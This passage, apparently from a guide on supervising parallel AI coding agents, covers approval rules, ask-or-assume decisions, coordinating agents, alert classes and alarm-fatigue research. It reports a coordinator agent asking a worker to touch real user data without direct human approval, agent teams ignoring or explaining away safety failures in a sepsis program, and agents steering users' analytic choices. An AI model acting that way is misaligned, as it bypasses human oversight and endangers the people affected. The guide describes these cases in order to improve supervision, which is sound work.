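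Users treat plans differently from single commands, and they rejected 39% of the multi-step plans that Claude Code proposed. This may be partly because people ask for a plan in order to revise it. But a plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often does not. For Ines, reading one plan at the start is probably a better use of attention than approving the thirty commands that carry it out.

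Many users have written rules to avoid prompts. In June 2026, 43% of active users had very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python command. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar option in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which passes such approvals to a separate reviewer agent.

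Automatic review still makes mistakes. When Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked a strengthened version of the classifier with methods new to it, the classifier missed 7% of the attacks. Anthropic still recommends human review for changes to production systems, according to 9to5Mac. If Ines keeps approval only for these changes, she will see few prompts and be more likely to read them.

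Experienced users also supervise differently. In Anthropic's autonomy study, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action beforehand, which leaves them little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Manual approval was the default at the time, and the Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's text, includes the caveat that part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learn the product. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from beginners in other ways.

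A supervisor can only intervene while watching. When Ines has one session open, she can see an agent heading in the wrong direction and stop it, but with five in the background she will often learn that an agent has gone wrong only when it finishes. The more she approves automatically, the more she depends on limits set in advance and on a report of what the agent decided for itself.

### When to ask and when to assume

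No permission mode answers the agent's questions about the task. For those, the supervisor can give every agent one rule: proceed on a recorded assumption when undoing it is cheap, and ask when it is not. Put as a formula, an agent should ask when

probability of being wrong × cost of undoing the mistake > cost of asking

Take a question that costs Ines 5 minutes. Her search agent does not know how many results to show on a page. It picks 20 and estimates a 40% chance that she wants another number. Changing it would take her 2 minutes, so the expected cost of assuming is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes. The agent should go ahead and leave a note:

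*Assumed 20 results per page. Alternative: 50, as on the orders page. To change it, edit one line in the search settings.*

Later the same agent finds 3,000 duplicate customer records that slow down the search. It could merge records with the same email address in the live database. It is 90% sure that a shared address means the same person, but some families share one, and merging their records would mix up their orders. Separating them again would take about 10 hours. The expected repair time is 0.1 × 600 = 60 minutes, so the agent should ask. Even if it were 99% sure, the expected repair time would be 6 minutes, still more than the question would take.

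In the meantime, the agent can write the merge script, run it on a copy of the database and list the doubtful cases. Ines then gets the question with the evidence she needs to answer it. The library agent could also have avoided its wait at 9:22 by assuming that paid licences were not allowed, comparing the two free libraries and noting what it had left out.

An assumption becomes harder to undo as more work depends on it. A date format may take two minutes to change at 10:00, but an afternoon once three other modules use it. An agent should therefore keep each assumption in one place in the code where possible, and reconsider whether to ask before building anything else on it. Ines should read the list of assumptions before the code, because a wrong assumption that she never notices can do more harm than the formula accounts for.

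An agent's estimate of its own error may be wrong too, so Ines is better off using the formula only outside a fixed set of cases in which the agent must always ask: spending money, deleting data that has no backup, contacting anyone outside the team, changing an interface that others use, or weakening security.

Claude Code seems to ask more questions on tasks with more to be unsure about. In Anthropic's study, it stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. These counts leave out cases where the agent guessed when it should have asked.

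An agent may influence the supervisor's answers to its questions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analyse data with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants did not know this, and followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the final policy recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments.

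Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in itself. But if Ines would accept the agent's preference anyway, she gains little from being asked about something she can easily undo. Where her own judgement matters, she should form a view before she reads the recommendation. This takes longer than answering the yes-or-no questions that Superset recommends, so she should reserve it for decisions that deserve the time.

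### A coordinating agent

Even with these rules, a dozen agents will each produce their own questions and results. A coordinating agent assigns work to the others, answers what it can and brings the rest to the supervisor.

Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes such an arrangement at Cindori, a software company where he works alone. He used to copy bug reports from a customer support session into a coding session and try to remember which agent was working on which part of the code. At the end of August 2026, he began giving each project a coordinating agent, which does not build anything itself. It starts a visible session for each piece of work. These sessions send their questions and follow-up tasks to the coordinator, which raises them with Groth in one conversation and keeps a list of current priorities. Another coordinator above the projects follows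 up on stalled work and sends him a digest each morning.

During the first month, with Codex, Groth still often opened individual sessions because the coordination was not good enough. He then moved the same set-up to Claude Code with a newer model, Opus 5.5, and credits the model with the improvement. One project, Backdrop, merged 478 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) in two weeks, and another merged 662 in five days, or about 132 a day. Reading that many at 4 minutes each would take nearly nine hours a day, so agents must do most of the checking. Groth's system uses a fresh agent as reviewer. The merge totals are little evidence of how useful the changes were.

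Zehentleitner (2026), in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, gives more detail about what went wrong. Six agents each built one part of an application for asking questions about documents, while a seventh coordinated them, reviewed and merged their changes, and handled releases. Zehentleitner could talk to any of the agents but mostly talked to the coordinator. The project took 78 hours from the first commit to handover. He spent 20 to 24 of those hours on planning, decisions, feedback and testing, while the agents recorded 138.5 hours of activity. The agents therefore worked around six hours for each of his, the same ratio that Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic.

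The main benefit for Zehentleitner was having a single point of contact. He did not have to remember which session was handling which problem, and he could continue a conversation while long tasks ran elsewhere. A coordinator can also use earlier decisions to answer a question. In this project, the agents kept 300 records of decisions, rejected alternatives and constraints beside the code, and read one another's records before building on them. The records needed maintenance, and two rounds of checking still found gaps.

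The coordinator also made mistakes. Agents' changes to shared files conflicted, the release tools had bugs, and a change to the user interface could go live before the server code it needed. Zehentleitner had insisted on approving any work on real user data in the session that would do it, so an approval passed on by another agent did not count. The coordinator once asked an agent to proceed without this direct approval, but the agent refused and the coordinator corrected itself. Without the rule, that request could have exposed people's data.

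A supervisor who hears only from the coordinator also loses direct evidence. Zehentleitner used the application himself and found several faults that the tests had missed. One chart drew on sources he had deselected, and some paragraphs in reports had gone unverified without any warning. A coordinator can pass on only what the agents noticed and reported. If it leaves out a warning, its summary looks the same as if nothing had gone wrong.

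### Why agent teams leave problems to one another

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of agents handles safety as well as a single agent. Their basic team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts and handed them out. The coders could not message one another.

In one task the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be $1,445. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how far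 to favour safety over cost.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6, so using a more capable model did not prevent the gap in this task. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

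Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as someone else's responsibility. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, as when each bystander in an emergency expects another to help. Staying within an assignment is usually a useful habit, but it can lead a coder to leave faults outside that assignment alone.

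Across the five models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points when the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix. This fits well with the explanation that these three behaviours caused the gap, but the study did not control them, so the analysis alone cannot prove it. In the recommender task, the link was weaker and appeared consistently only with Opus 4.7.

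They then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap on the sepsis task, perhaps because coders that never ran the complete program had little to report. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not close the gap either, nor did several forms of review.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the basic team. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file to fix a problem. A written safety specification that the manager shared with all the coders added 15 points by itself. It seems to have made the agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it did not lead them to test more. Combining the two added 32 points and was the most reliable arrangement on both programming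 tasks, though with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap on the recommender.

The experiments show that a reporting line is a weak safeguard when nobody has the job of looking at the whole result. They do not show how often a coordinator fails to pass a warning to a person, because the teams had no human supervisor. All the models were Anthropic's, and the tasks had goals that no solution could meet.

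With three sessions, Ines can ask the agents herself and has little need of a coordinator. If she ran a dozen, she could use one for routine questions and let a different agent test the combined result and fix what it finds. Each working agent should still be able to ask her directly about cases on her always-ask list. She should give those approvals in the session that will act on them, as Zehentleitner did, and try the finished software herself.

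## Deciding which events deserve an alert

However well Ines writes her briefs, her agents will keep producing events, and most won't need her attention. If every event raises the same banner, she has to open each one to find out whether it matters. She can sort events in advance by asking how much harm each minute of delay would do and whether only she can deal with the event.

### Four classes of event

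Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out the cost of delay for email alerts at Microsoft Research. In their model, losses build up at some rate while a message goes unread. An alert is worth sending if it prevents more loss than the interruption causes. In simplified form:

value of an alert = loss per minute × minutes until the person would have looked anyway − interruption cost

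Suppose Ines checks her agents every 20 minutes without prompting, so an event at a random moment waits 10 minutes on average, and that she loses 2 minutes when an alert interrupts her mid-sentence. The alert is worth sending if she would lose more than 12 seconds for each minute the event waits.

She has to estimate the loss herself. If customers can't pay, a minute of delay is clearly worse than losing 12 seconds of her time. For an idle agent on a background task, she might give up 3 seconds to save it a minute. At that rate, the nineteen-minute wait over the licence question was equivalent to losing about a minute of her time, less than she would lose to a badly timed alert. But if she were leaving for an hour-long meeting, the same question could wait an hour, equivalent to losing 3 minutes, so she should see it before she goes.

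The harm from ignoring an event doesn't always grow steadily. If a cloud machine deletes unsaved work after an hour of inactivity, ignoring it for 55 minutes does almost no harm, but waiting a few minutes more loses the work. An event like this needs a deadline, so that its priority can rise as the deadline approaches.

Ines does not need an alert about a problem that someone or something else can fix, even if the problem causes a serious delay. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, includes the principle that every alarm should be relevant to the operator and have a defined response. If the agent is already repairing a failed build, a banner about the failure gives Ines nothing to do.

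For each event, she can work through these steps:

1. If a retry, another agent or a colleague can deal with it, send it there, and continue only if that fails.
2. If only Ines can act and delay costs more than an interruption, *interrupt now*.
3. If only Ines can act and delay costs something, but less than an interruption, *hold for a breakpoint*, a natural boundary in her work such as the end of a paragraph.
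4. If she should know or decide something eventually and delay costs practically nothing, put it in a *digest*, a periodic summary.
5. If she has nothing to do or decide, *record only*.

| Event | Cost of delay | Can only Ines act? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has pushed a secret key to a public page | High: strangers may be using it | Yes, she has to cancel the key | Interrupt now |
| A release fails halfway and customers cannot pay | High | Yes, she approves production changes | Interrupt now |
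| An agent has a question about a fix that a customer is waiting for | High | Yes | Interrupt now |
| The library agent asks about a paid licence | Low: one idle agent | Yes | Hold for a breakpoint |
| An agent requests permission to install a library | Low | Yes | Hold for a breakpoint |
| A session ends because the disk is full | Low | Yes | Hold for a breakpoint |
| A three-minute test run is still going after 15 minutes, and a restart did not help | Low | Yes | Hold for a breakpoint |
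| The payment tests are ready for review | Practically none | Yes | Digest |
| The search agent assumes 20 results per page | Practically none | Yes | Digest |
| A low-priority session reaches its spending limit and stops | Practically none | Yes, she can raise the limit | Digest |
| A download fails, then succeeds on the second try | None | No | Record only |
| An agent saves its work and begins the next step | None | No | Record only |

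Events of the same kind can belong to different classes. For example, two of the twelve are questions from blocked agents, and they differ only in who is waiting for the result. A safeguard can also lower an event's class. Without the spending limit, the session would keep spending money every minute, and Ines might need to know at once.

### Why agents judge urgency badly

Letting each agent mark its own messages as urgent works badly, though it would be simpler. To explain why, an engineer in the study by Wilmers and colleagues compared agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they need a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger.

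Hochstein attributes the problem to agents' lack of information about the person. He cites a paper by Klein, Woods and colleagues on making automation a "team player", which lists two requirements that agents still fail to meet. They need a model of what the people involved believe and do, and the ability to observe those people and infer their current state and intentions. Ines's library agent may detect that it cannot continue, but it has no information about her document due at noon or the payment page that another agent has just broken. At best, it can estimate how much a delay would affect its own task, and it has no basis for comparing that with the effect of interrupting her.

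Agents can still supply facts, and Ines can require them to state in every request what has stopped, what work can continue meanwhile, whether the proposed action is reversible and whether there is a deadline. When she starts the session, she adds who is waiting for the result and which live systems it can affect. Software can then assign the class by rule from these facts, so a note that payments are failing would reach her immediately even if it were politely worded, and a request for a licence decision would wait even if it were headed "URGENT".

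Fixed rules will miss emergencies that nobody foresaw. An agent should therefore be able to report certain conditions directly, such as an exposed key or continuing data loss, and the software should check these reports where possible. Some Anthropic employees have tried using an agent to triage requests from other agents. Such an agent can compare requests from different sessions, which no single session can do, but it also needs information about what the supervisor is working on.

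### Detecting stalls

Software can only sort the events it receives, and a stalled agent sends none. *Long-running coding agents* (Hall, 2026) describes six sessions that all show the status "working", which is accurate because each process is running. But two are building the same feature, one is waiting for a test process that will never exit, and another keeps rewriting a file to satisfy an impossible instruction.

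Software can look for a stall in three ways.

Elapsed time is the simplest trigger for an alert. The test suite that Ines's search agent started at 9:24 normally takes three minutes. An alert set at three times that duration would have warned her at 9:33, eight minutes before she noticed. Hall warns against relying on elapsed time alone, since twenty minutes may be right for a slow integration test but not for switching between two incompatible designs.

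Software can detect the second of Hall's examples by looking for repeated actions. It can save each command with its result and count how often the same command fails with the same error. It can also compute a short fingerprint of every file after each edit. If a file returns to an earlier version, the agent may be stuck in a loop. Some repetition is normal, such as checking every 30 seconds whether a deployment has finished, so commands meant to wait need an exemption.

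Missing output means that the agent is active but produces nothing useful, such as changed files, new test results or findings. If the test suite usually prints a line every few seconds, two minutes of silence would have been suspicious at 9:26. A research agent may read for much longer without writing anything, so Ines can ask it for regular checkpoints instead. Hall's checkpoints list what has changed, what the agent has verified, what remains and what is blocked, with commands and files as evidence. When an agent cannot show what has changed since the last checkpoint, Hall inspects the run before letting it continue.

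None of these signals would catch the two sessions building the same feature, because both are making progress. Comparing the lists of files they have changed might reveal the overlap.

When an agent seems to have stalled, the software can try to get it working again before alerting Ines. It can end the overdue command and return a timeout to the agent, or ask the agent for a checkpoint. If the agent then resumes useful work, the software should record the event without sending an alert. If the command hangs again, Ines may be the only one who knows that the tests need a database, so the software should alert her at her next breakpoint.

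### When most events are harmless

Software can only guess whether an agent is stalled or a result is wrong. Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when real problems are rare.

Suppose Ines's sessions produce 200 such uncertain events a day, of which 4 need action. A detector catches 90% of the events that need action and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- correct alerts: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6
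- false alerts: 196 × 0.05 = 9.8
- all alerts: 3.6 + 9.8 = 13.4
- share that matter: 3.6 / 13.4 = 27%

Nearly three out of four alerts are false, even though the detector raises no alert for 95% of harmless events. It also misses two important events per five-day week.

Most detectors give each event a score and send an alert above a certain threshold, so Ines can raise the threshold to get fewer false alerts. How many more events she then misses depends on how far the scores of harmless and important events overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal width, the same detector gives:

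| Harmless events flagged | Important events caught | Alerts per day | Alerts that matter | Important events missed per week (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 43 | 9% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 90% | 13 | 27% | 2 |
| 1% | 73% | 5 | 60% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 2 | 90% | 11 |

With the highest threshold, almost every alert is worth reading, but Ines misses more than half of the events that need her attention. How often a detector's alerts are right is therefore never enough on its own to judge the detector.

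Moving from 5% to 1% removes about eight false alerts a day and adds 0.7 misses. At 2 minutes per false alert, Ines saves about 22 minutes for each extra miss. That is a good trade for idle background agents, since an agent that wastes 3 seconds of her time per idle minute could sit for seven hours before she lost the 22 minutes she had saved. Missing an exposed key would do far more harm than the saved time could justify. She should set a low threshold for the few conditions that can do serious harm and a high one for ordinary stalls.

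A missed event also does less harm if it remains visible somewhere. If suspected stalls below the alert threshold appear in a list that Ines checks every half hour, she still finds them, but later.

She can also remove harmless events before they reach the detector. If rules set aside 100 of the 196, such as retries that succeeded, and the detector still flags 5% of the rest, false alerts fall from 9.8 to 4.8. The share of alerts that matter rises from 27% to 43%, with no additional misses. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a detector seldom flags events that a simple rule can recognise as harmless.

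### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Getting many alerts that need no action can also make people respond to later ones more slowly or not at all. This is called *alarm fatigue*. Researchers have studied it most in hospitals, because patient monitors there produce enormous numbers of alarms.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm of 461 intensive care patients and had nurse scientists check 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms by hand. Accuracy ranged from 3.3% to 68.7% across the six types of rhythm alarm they checked. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, by one of Drew's colleagues, 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms in a month, over 1,000 per bed per day.

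An accurate alarm may still need no response. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises an analysis of 551 hours of video from a children's ward. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. The median response time was 10.4 minutes.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested whether nurses respond more slowly after many alarms that need no action. They filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours and measured how long each took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room. As the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the preceding two hours rose from under 30 to 80 or more, the modelled response time rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive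 care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

On the ward, nurses' median response time was 9.8 minutes after few useless alarms and 8.3 after many, but the slowest quarter of responses took more than 18 minutes after few useless alarms and more than 57 after many. Looking only at the median response time can therefore miss these long delays.

Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, so some nurses may have responded late because they were busy. A nurse who has just checked a stable patient may also be right to delay. The results are consistent with alarm fatigue but don't prove it. The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms, which is a more direct sign of lost trust.

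Responses to high-severity alarms seem to slow less as alarm volume rises. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took less than one second longer to confirm high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds longer to confirm low-severity ones. Again, this is an association, but it supports reserving a separate class of alert for emergencies.

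### Alarm limits in process control

Oil refineries and power stations have numerical limits for alarms. Two widely used documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA 18.2, an American standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their targets for each operator:

- about one alarm per ten minutes on average
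- no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes
- less than 1% of the time in an *alarm flood*, which begins above ten alarms in ten minutes and ends below five
- about 80% of alarms at low priority, 15% at medium and 5% at high
- fewer than five *stale* alarms (ISA) or ten (EEMUA), meaning alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as a day
- no *chattering* alarms, which repeatedly switch on and off

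An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant recover before the next alarm. These targets draw on the third edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA published the fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in November 2024.

Many plants have far exceeded the targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. High-priority alarms made up 35% of the total instead of the recommended 5%. The figures come from Matrikon, a company that sells alarm software, but accident investigations describe the same problem. Before the 1998 gas explosions at Longford, Australia, which killed two people, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. Yokogawa's *Too Much Information* quotes the official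 report on the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, where two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before it.

A few faulty alarms often cause most of the load. In one petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one went off 921 times in a week. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports an analysis of over 40 million alarm events on 11 ships. Crews silenced alarms without reading them or physically bypassed the circuits. Fixing the ten most frequent alarms could have cut the load by nearly 40%. On one cruise ship, engineers almost halved the number of alarms in six months by replacing faulty sensors, correcting valves and adjusting existing systems.

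### What transfers to agents

Once a week, Ines can count which rules produced the most alerts and how many of those alerts she acted on. If one rule produced half of all alerts and she acted on none of them, she should fix or remove it before adjusting anything else. Fixing the source is likely to help more than trying harder to pay attention. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports that nurses' response times were 15% to 23% shorter with a reminder, but a reminder leaves the useless alarms in place.

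The remedies for chattering and floods also apply to agent sessions. If a session switches between "working" and "needs input" several times a minute, the software should wait until the state has lasted a minute before it sends an alert. If a network outage or a full disk stops all six of Ines's sessions, the software should send her one alert about the shared cause instead of one for each session.

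The control-room target of one alarm per ten minutes is at most an upper limit for Ines, because she has a document to write, while an operator's main job is watching the plant. Six alerts an hour at 5 minutes each, including the switching minute, would take half her time. Three agents with her usual 20-minute runs produce about seven requests an hour, so most have to wait for a breakpoint. The detector with 13 alerts a day would easily meet the target, although three quarters of its alerts are false.

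The priority percentages are a useful warning sign but a poor target. If a third of Ines's alerts are in the interrupt-now class, she is probably marking too many events as urgent, or her agents have access to too many live systems. If the share is below 5%, she doesn't need to raise it.

A missed alarm in a plant or hospital can lead to a death, so engineers and doctors have good reason to accept many false ones. In most agent sessions, a missed alert leads only to idle time, so the supervisor can accept more misses, except with agents that can change production systems or move money. The size of the effects found in hospitals does not carry over to agent supervision either, since nurses look after patients in person and often have to leave one to check another. In the closest evidence from agent supervision, Anthropic's testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as they went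 through more permission prompts.

### Matching the signal to the class

If the alert for a finished background task sounds the same as the alert for an exposed key, Ines has to interrupt her work to tell them apart, so sorting the events has helped her little. Gluck, Bunt and McGrenere (2007) tested whether giving more useful messages stronger signals helps, in *Matching Attentional Draw with Utility in Interruption*.

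In a first experiment, researchers showed 12 participants ten visual signals during simple computer tasks and measured how quickly the participants noticed them. Noticing times differed clearly between three of the signals. Participants took about 9 seconds to notice an exclamation mark on an icon in the corner, about 3 seconds to notice an icon that slowly grew and shrank, and about 1 second to notice an icon that followed the mouse pointer.

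In a second experiment, 24 people played a 64-card memory game with three kinds of hint. The best hints revealed five matching pairs, the average ones sometimes helped to find a pair, and the worst were remarks about things like the weather. In one condition, better hints came with stronger signals. In another, all hints used the medium signal, and a third had no hints.

Participants found the matched signals less annoying than the uniform ones and felt that the hints helped them more. Fifteen of the 20 people in the analysis preferred the matched condition. Scores and reported workload did not differ between conditions, although learning and tiredness during the session made the scores hard to interpret. The experiment is evidence that matching makes interruptions more tolerable, which may keep people from switching them off, but it does not show that matching makes people more productive.

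In the first experiment, the icon that followed the pointer carried no message, and 82% of participants found it the most annoying signal. In the second, it announced the best hints, and 35% said without prompting that they liked or loved it. People seem to accept a strong signal if it reliably brings something useful. Unlike these hints, agent alerts usually concern a different task from the one Ines is doing, so even a useful alert breaks her concentration.

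| Class | Signal | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt now | A distinctive sound and a banner that stays until Ines responds, also on her phone | A red entry at the top of the list |
| Hold for a breakpoint | No sound; a banner once she reaches a breakpoint | A number on the application's icon and an amber entry |
| Digest | No signal of its own | An uncoloured entry in the next digest |
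| Record only | None | A line in a searchable log |

Horvitz and colleagues treat the form of an alert as part of how disruptive it is. A window that covers the supervisor's work and has to be dismissed is more disruptive than a banner that disappears by itself, so only interrupt-now events should use one. A disappearing banner is easy to miss, as Ines found at 9:22, so the number on the icon should stay until she has dealt with the event. Red should appear nowhere else in the interface, because overuse would soon make it as uninformative as the word "urgent" in an agent's message.

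Gluck and colleagues did not tell participants how signals and hints were related, and a quarter of them never worked it out. Ines can avoid this by writing down her rules and using the same signals for every agent. She also has to be able to rely on them, because some participants understood the pattern but did not trust it and kept checking the weakest signal. If Ines finds even one exposed key in her evening digest, she will probably start opening everything again.

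## Deciding when to interrupt

Most events that only Ines can handle should wait for a breakpoint. Holding an alert makes the interruption less disruptive, but meanwhile an agent sits idle or a problem grows. How long to hold it depends on how disruptive it would be to interrupt her now, how much harm the delay would do, and how soon a breakpoint is likely to come.

### What an interruption costs

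Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, shadowed 24 managers, financial analysts and software developers at a company that provided IT and accounting services. They observed each person for about three days, more than 700 hours in all, and timed every activity to the second. They grouped the activities by purpose into *working spheres*, such as fixing a client's application. On average, people spent 11 minutes in one sphere before switching or being interrupted, and 57% of these stretches ended in an interruption.

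Participants found some interruptions helpful because they related to what they were working on. They complained about interruptions that moved them to a different area of work. One said he forgot what he had been testing and sometimes tested the same thing again. Most alerts from background agents are disruptive in this way.

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged email and chat alerts and window use on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After switching to their email, participants took nearly 10 minutes on average to go back to any of the programs they had left. When they had responded to the alert immediately, they took about 16 more minutes to resume what they had been doing. After 27% of alerts, more than two hours passed before they returned to the window they had been using.

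Reading the message took up only part of this time, because once people had opened their email, they also read and wrote other messages and looked at other programs. They underestimated how long this took. But Iqbal and Horvitz had no comparison group without alerts, and they counted any switch to email or chat within 15 seconds of an alert as a response to it. Everyone they interviewed also checked email unprompted. The logs therefore show how long people stayed away from their work, but not how much of that time away was caused by the alerts.

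In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German students, answer sets of 12 emails in the role of a personnel manager. In two of the three conditions, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes to ask questions. Not counting the time spent on those questions, participants finished in under 21 minutes with interruptions and in 22.8 minutes without. When interrupted, they made no more errors, but they wrote slightly shorter emails and rated their stress at over 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions. They also reported more frustration, time pressure and effort.

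Participants worked about equally fast and reported similar stress whether the interrupting questions concerned personnel matters or the company party, so related interruptions may feel helpful but take as much time and cause as much stress as unrelated ones. The finding that interrupted people work faster probably applies more narrowly, because participants answered simple emails from a fact sheet, and someone tracing a bug through unfamiliar code has much more to forget.

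Other experiments varied the moment of the interruption. Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave people tasks such as adding, counting and reading comprehension, and introduced a second task either during one of these or between two. According to Iqbal and Bailey's *Oasis*, people interrupted midway took up to 27% longer, made up to twice as many errors and felt up to twice as much anxiety. Adamczyk and Bailey's *If Not Now, When?* compared different moments within a single task. Iqbal and Bailey report that this and later experiments found that people resumed work sooner and felt less frustrated when notifications came at breakpoints. The same alert can therefore disrupt Ines less if it arrives a few minutes later, at a breakpoint.

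### Where the figure of 23 minutes comes from

Writers often say that people need about 23 minutes to regain their focus after an interruption. The essay *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale*, by the blogger alexriosme, traces the number to an interview and says nobody has found it in a paper. The exact number does come from an interview, but researchers have published a corresponding measurement.

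In the 2005 office study, people who resumed interrupted work on the same day did so after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. When Mark later had observations of 36 people, the average was 23 minutes and 15 seconds. She gave that figure in a Gallup interview, *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*, and again in the slides for a talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008). People still cite both figures. In a University of California interview, for example, Cara Capuano asked Mark to explain "25 minutes".

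Both averages measure the time from leaving a piece of work to returning to it. In between, people worked in about two other spheres, so they spent much of the 23 minutes on other work rather than on recovering their concentration. The average also includes interruptions that people started themselves, which in the 2005 data led to longer absences (29 minutes) than interruptions from outside (just under 23). The standard deviation was 55 minutes, more than twice the average, which suggests that a few very long absences raised the average and most were shorter than that.

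The figure doesn't apply if Ines answers one agent's question and goes straight back to her document. It comes closer to applying if, after answering, she checks on two other agents and her email before going back.

A study of programmers by Parnin and Rugaber is more relevant to how long it takes to resume work. According to alexriosme, they analysed more than 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers, who typically took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code again after an interruption. In only 7% of sessions did the programmer make an edit before looking through other parts of the code. Some of that reading might have been necessary anyway, so the interruption may not account for all of the 10 to 15 minutes. For short laboratory tasks, the lag lasts only seconds. Ines should therefore estimate how long she takes to resume each kind of work separately.

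### Bounded deferral

*Bounded deferral* means holding an alert while the recipient is busy, but never longer than a set limit. The software follows these steps:

1. If the person is free when the alert arrives, deliver it.
2. If the person is busy, hold the alert and start a timer.
3. If the person becomes free before the timer reaches the limit, deliver the alert then.
4. If the person is still busy at the limit, deliver it anyway.

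*Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) examined how long such a limit would need to be. The study first used five hours of office video from each of two people, who had labelled how disruptive an interruption would be at every moment as low, medium or high. A programme manager's label was high 20% of the time, in stretches averaging 21 seconds. A software developer's was high 29% of the time, in stretches averaging 202 seconds.

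They then collected data from 113 Microsoft employees who had set their own rules for what counted as "busy". The rules could refer to what the person was doing on the computer and to whether a microphone picked up conversation nearby. Any time the rules didn't cover counted as free. Over three working days, the software recorded 4,803 busy periods, which lasted 43 seconds on average. The great majority ended within one or two minutes.

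Horvitz and colleagues treat these durations as an upper limit on the wait, because an alert can arrive partway through a busy period. This is true of any single period, but alerts that arrive at random times are more likely to fall in long periods than in short ones. If busy periods average 43 seconds with a standard deviation of 52, the average wait would be (43² + 52²) / (2 × 43) = 53 seconds, which is 10 seconds longer than the average busy period.

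Finally, they took a week of email from two people and compared the arrival times with the log of busy periods. If the software had announced every message immediately, it would have interrupted the first person 20 times during busy periods and the second 80 times. A four-minute limit would have reduced these numbers to 4 and 0. For the second person, a limit of just over a minute would have been enough for all messages that the email software classed as highly urgent.

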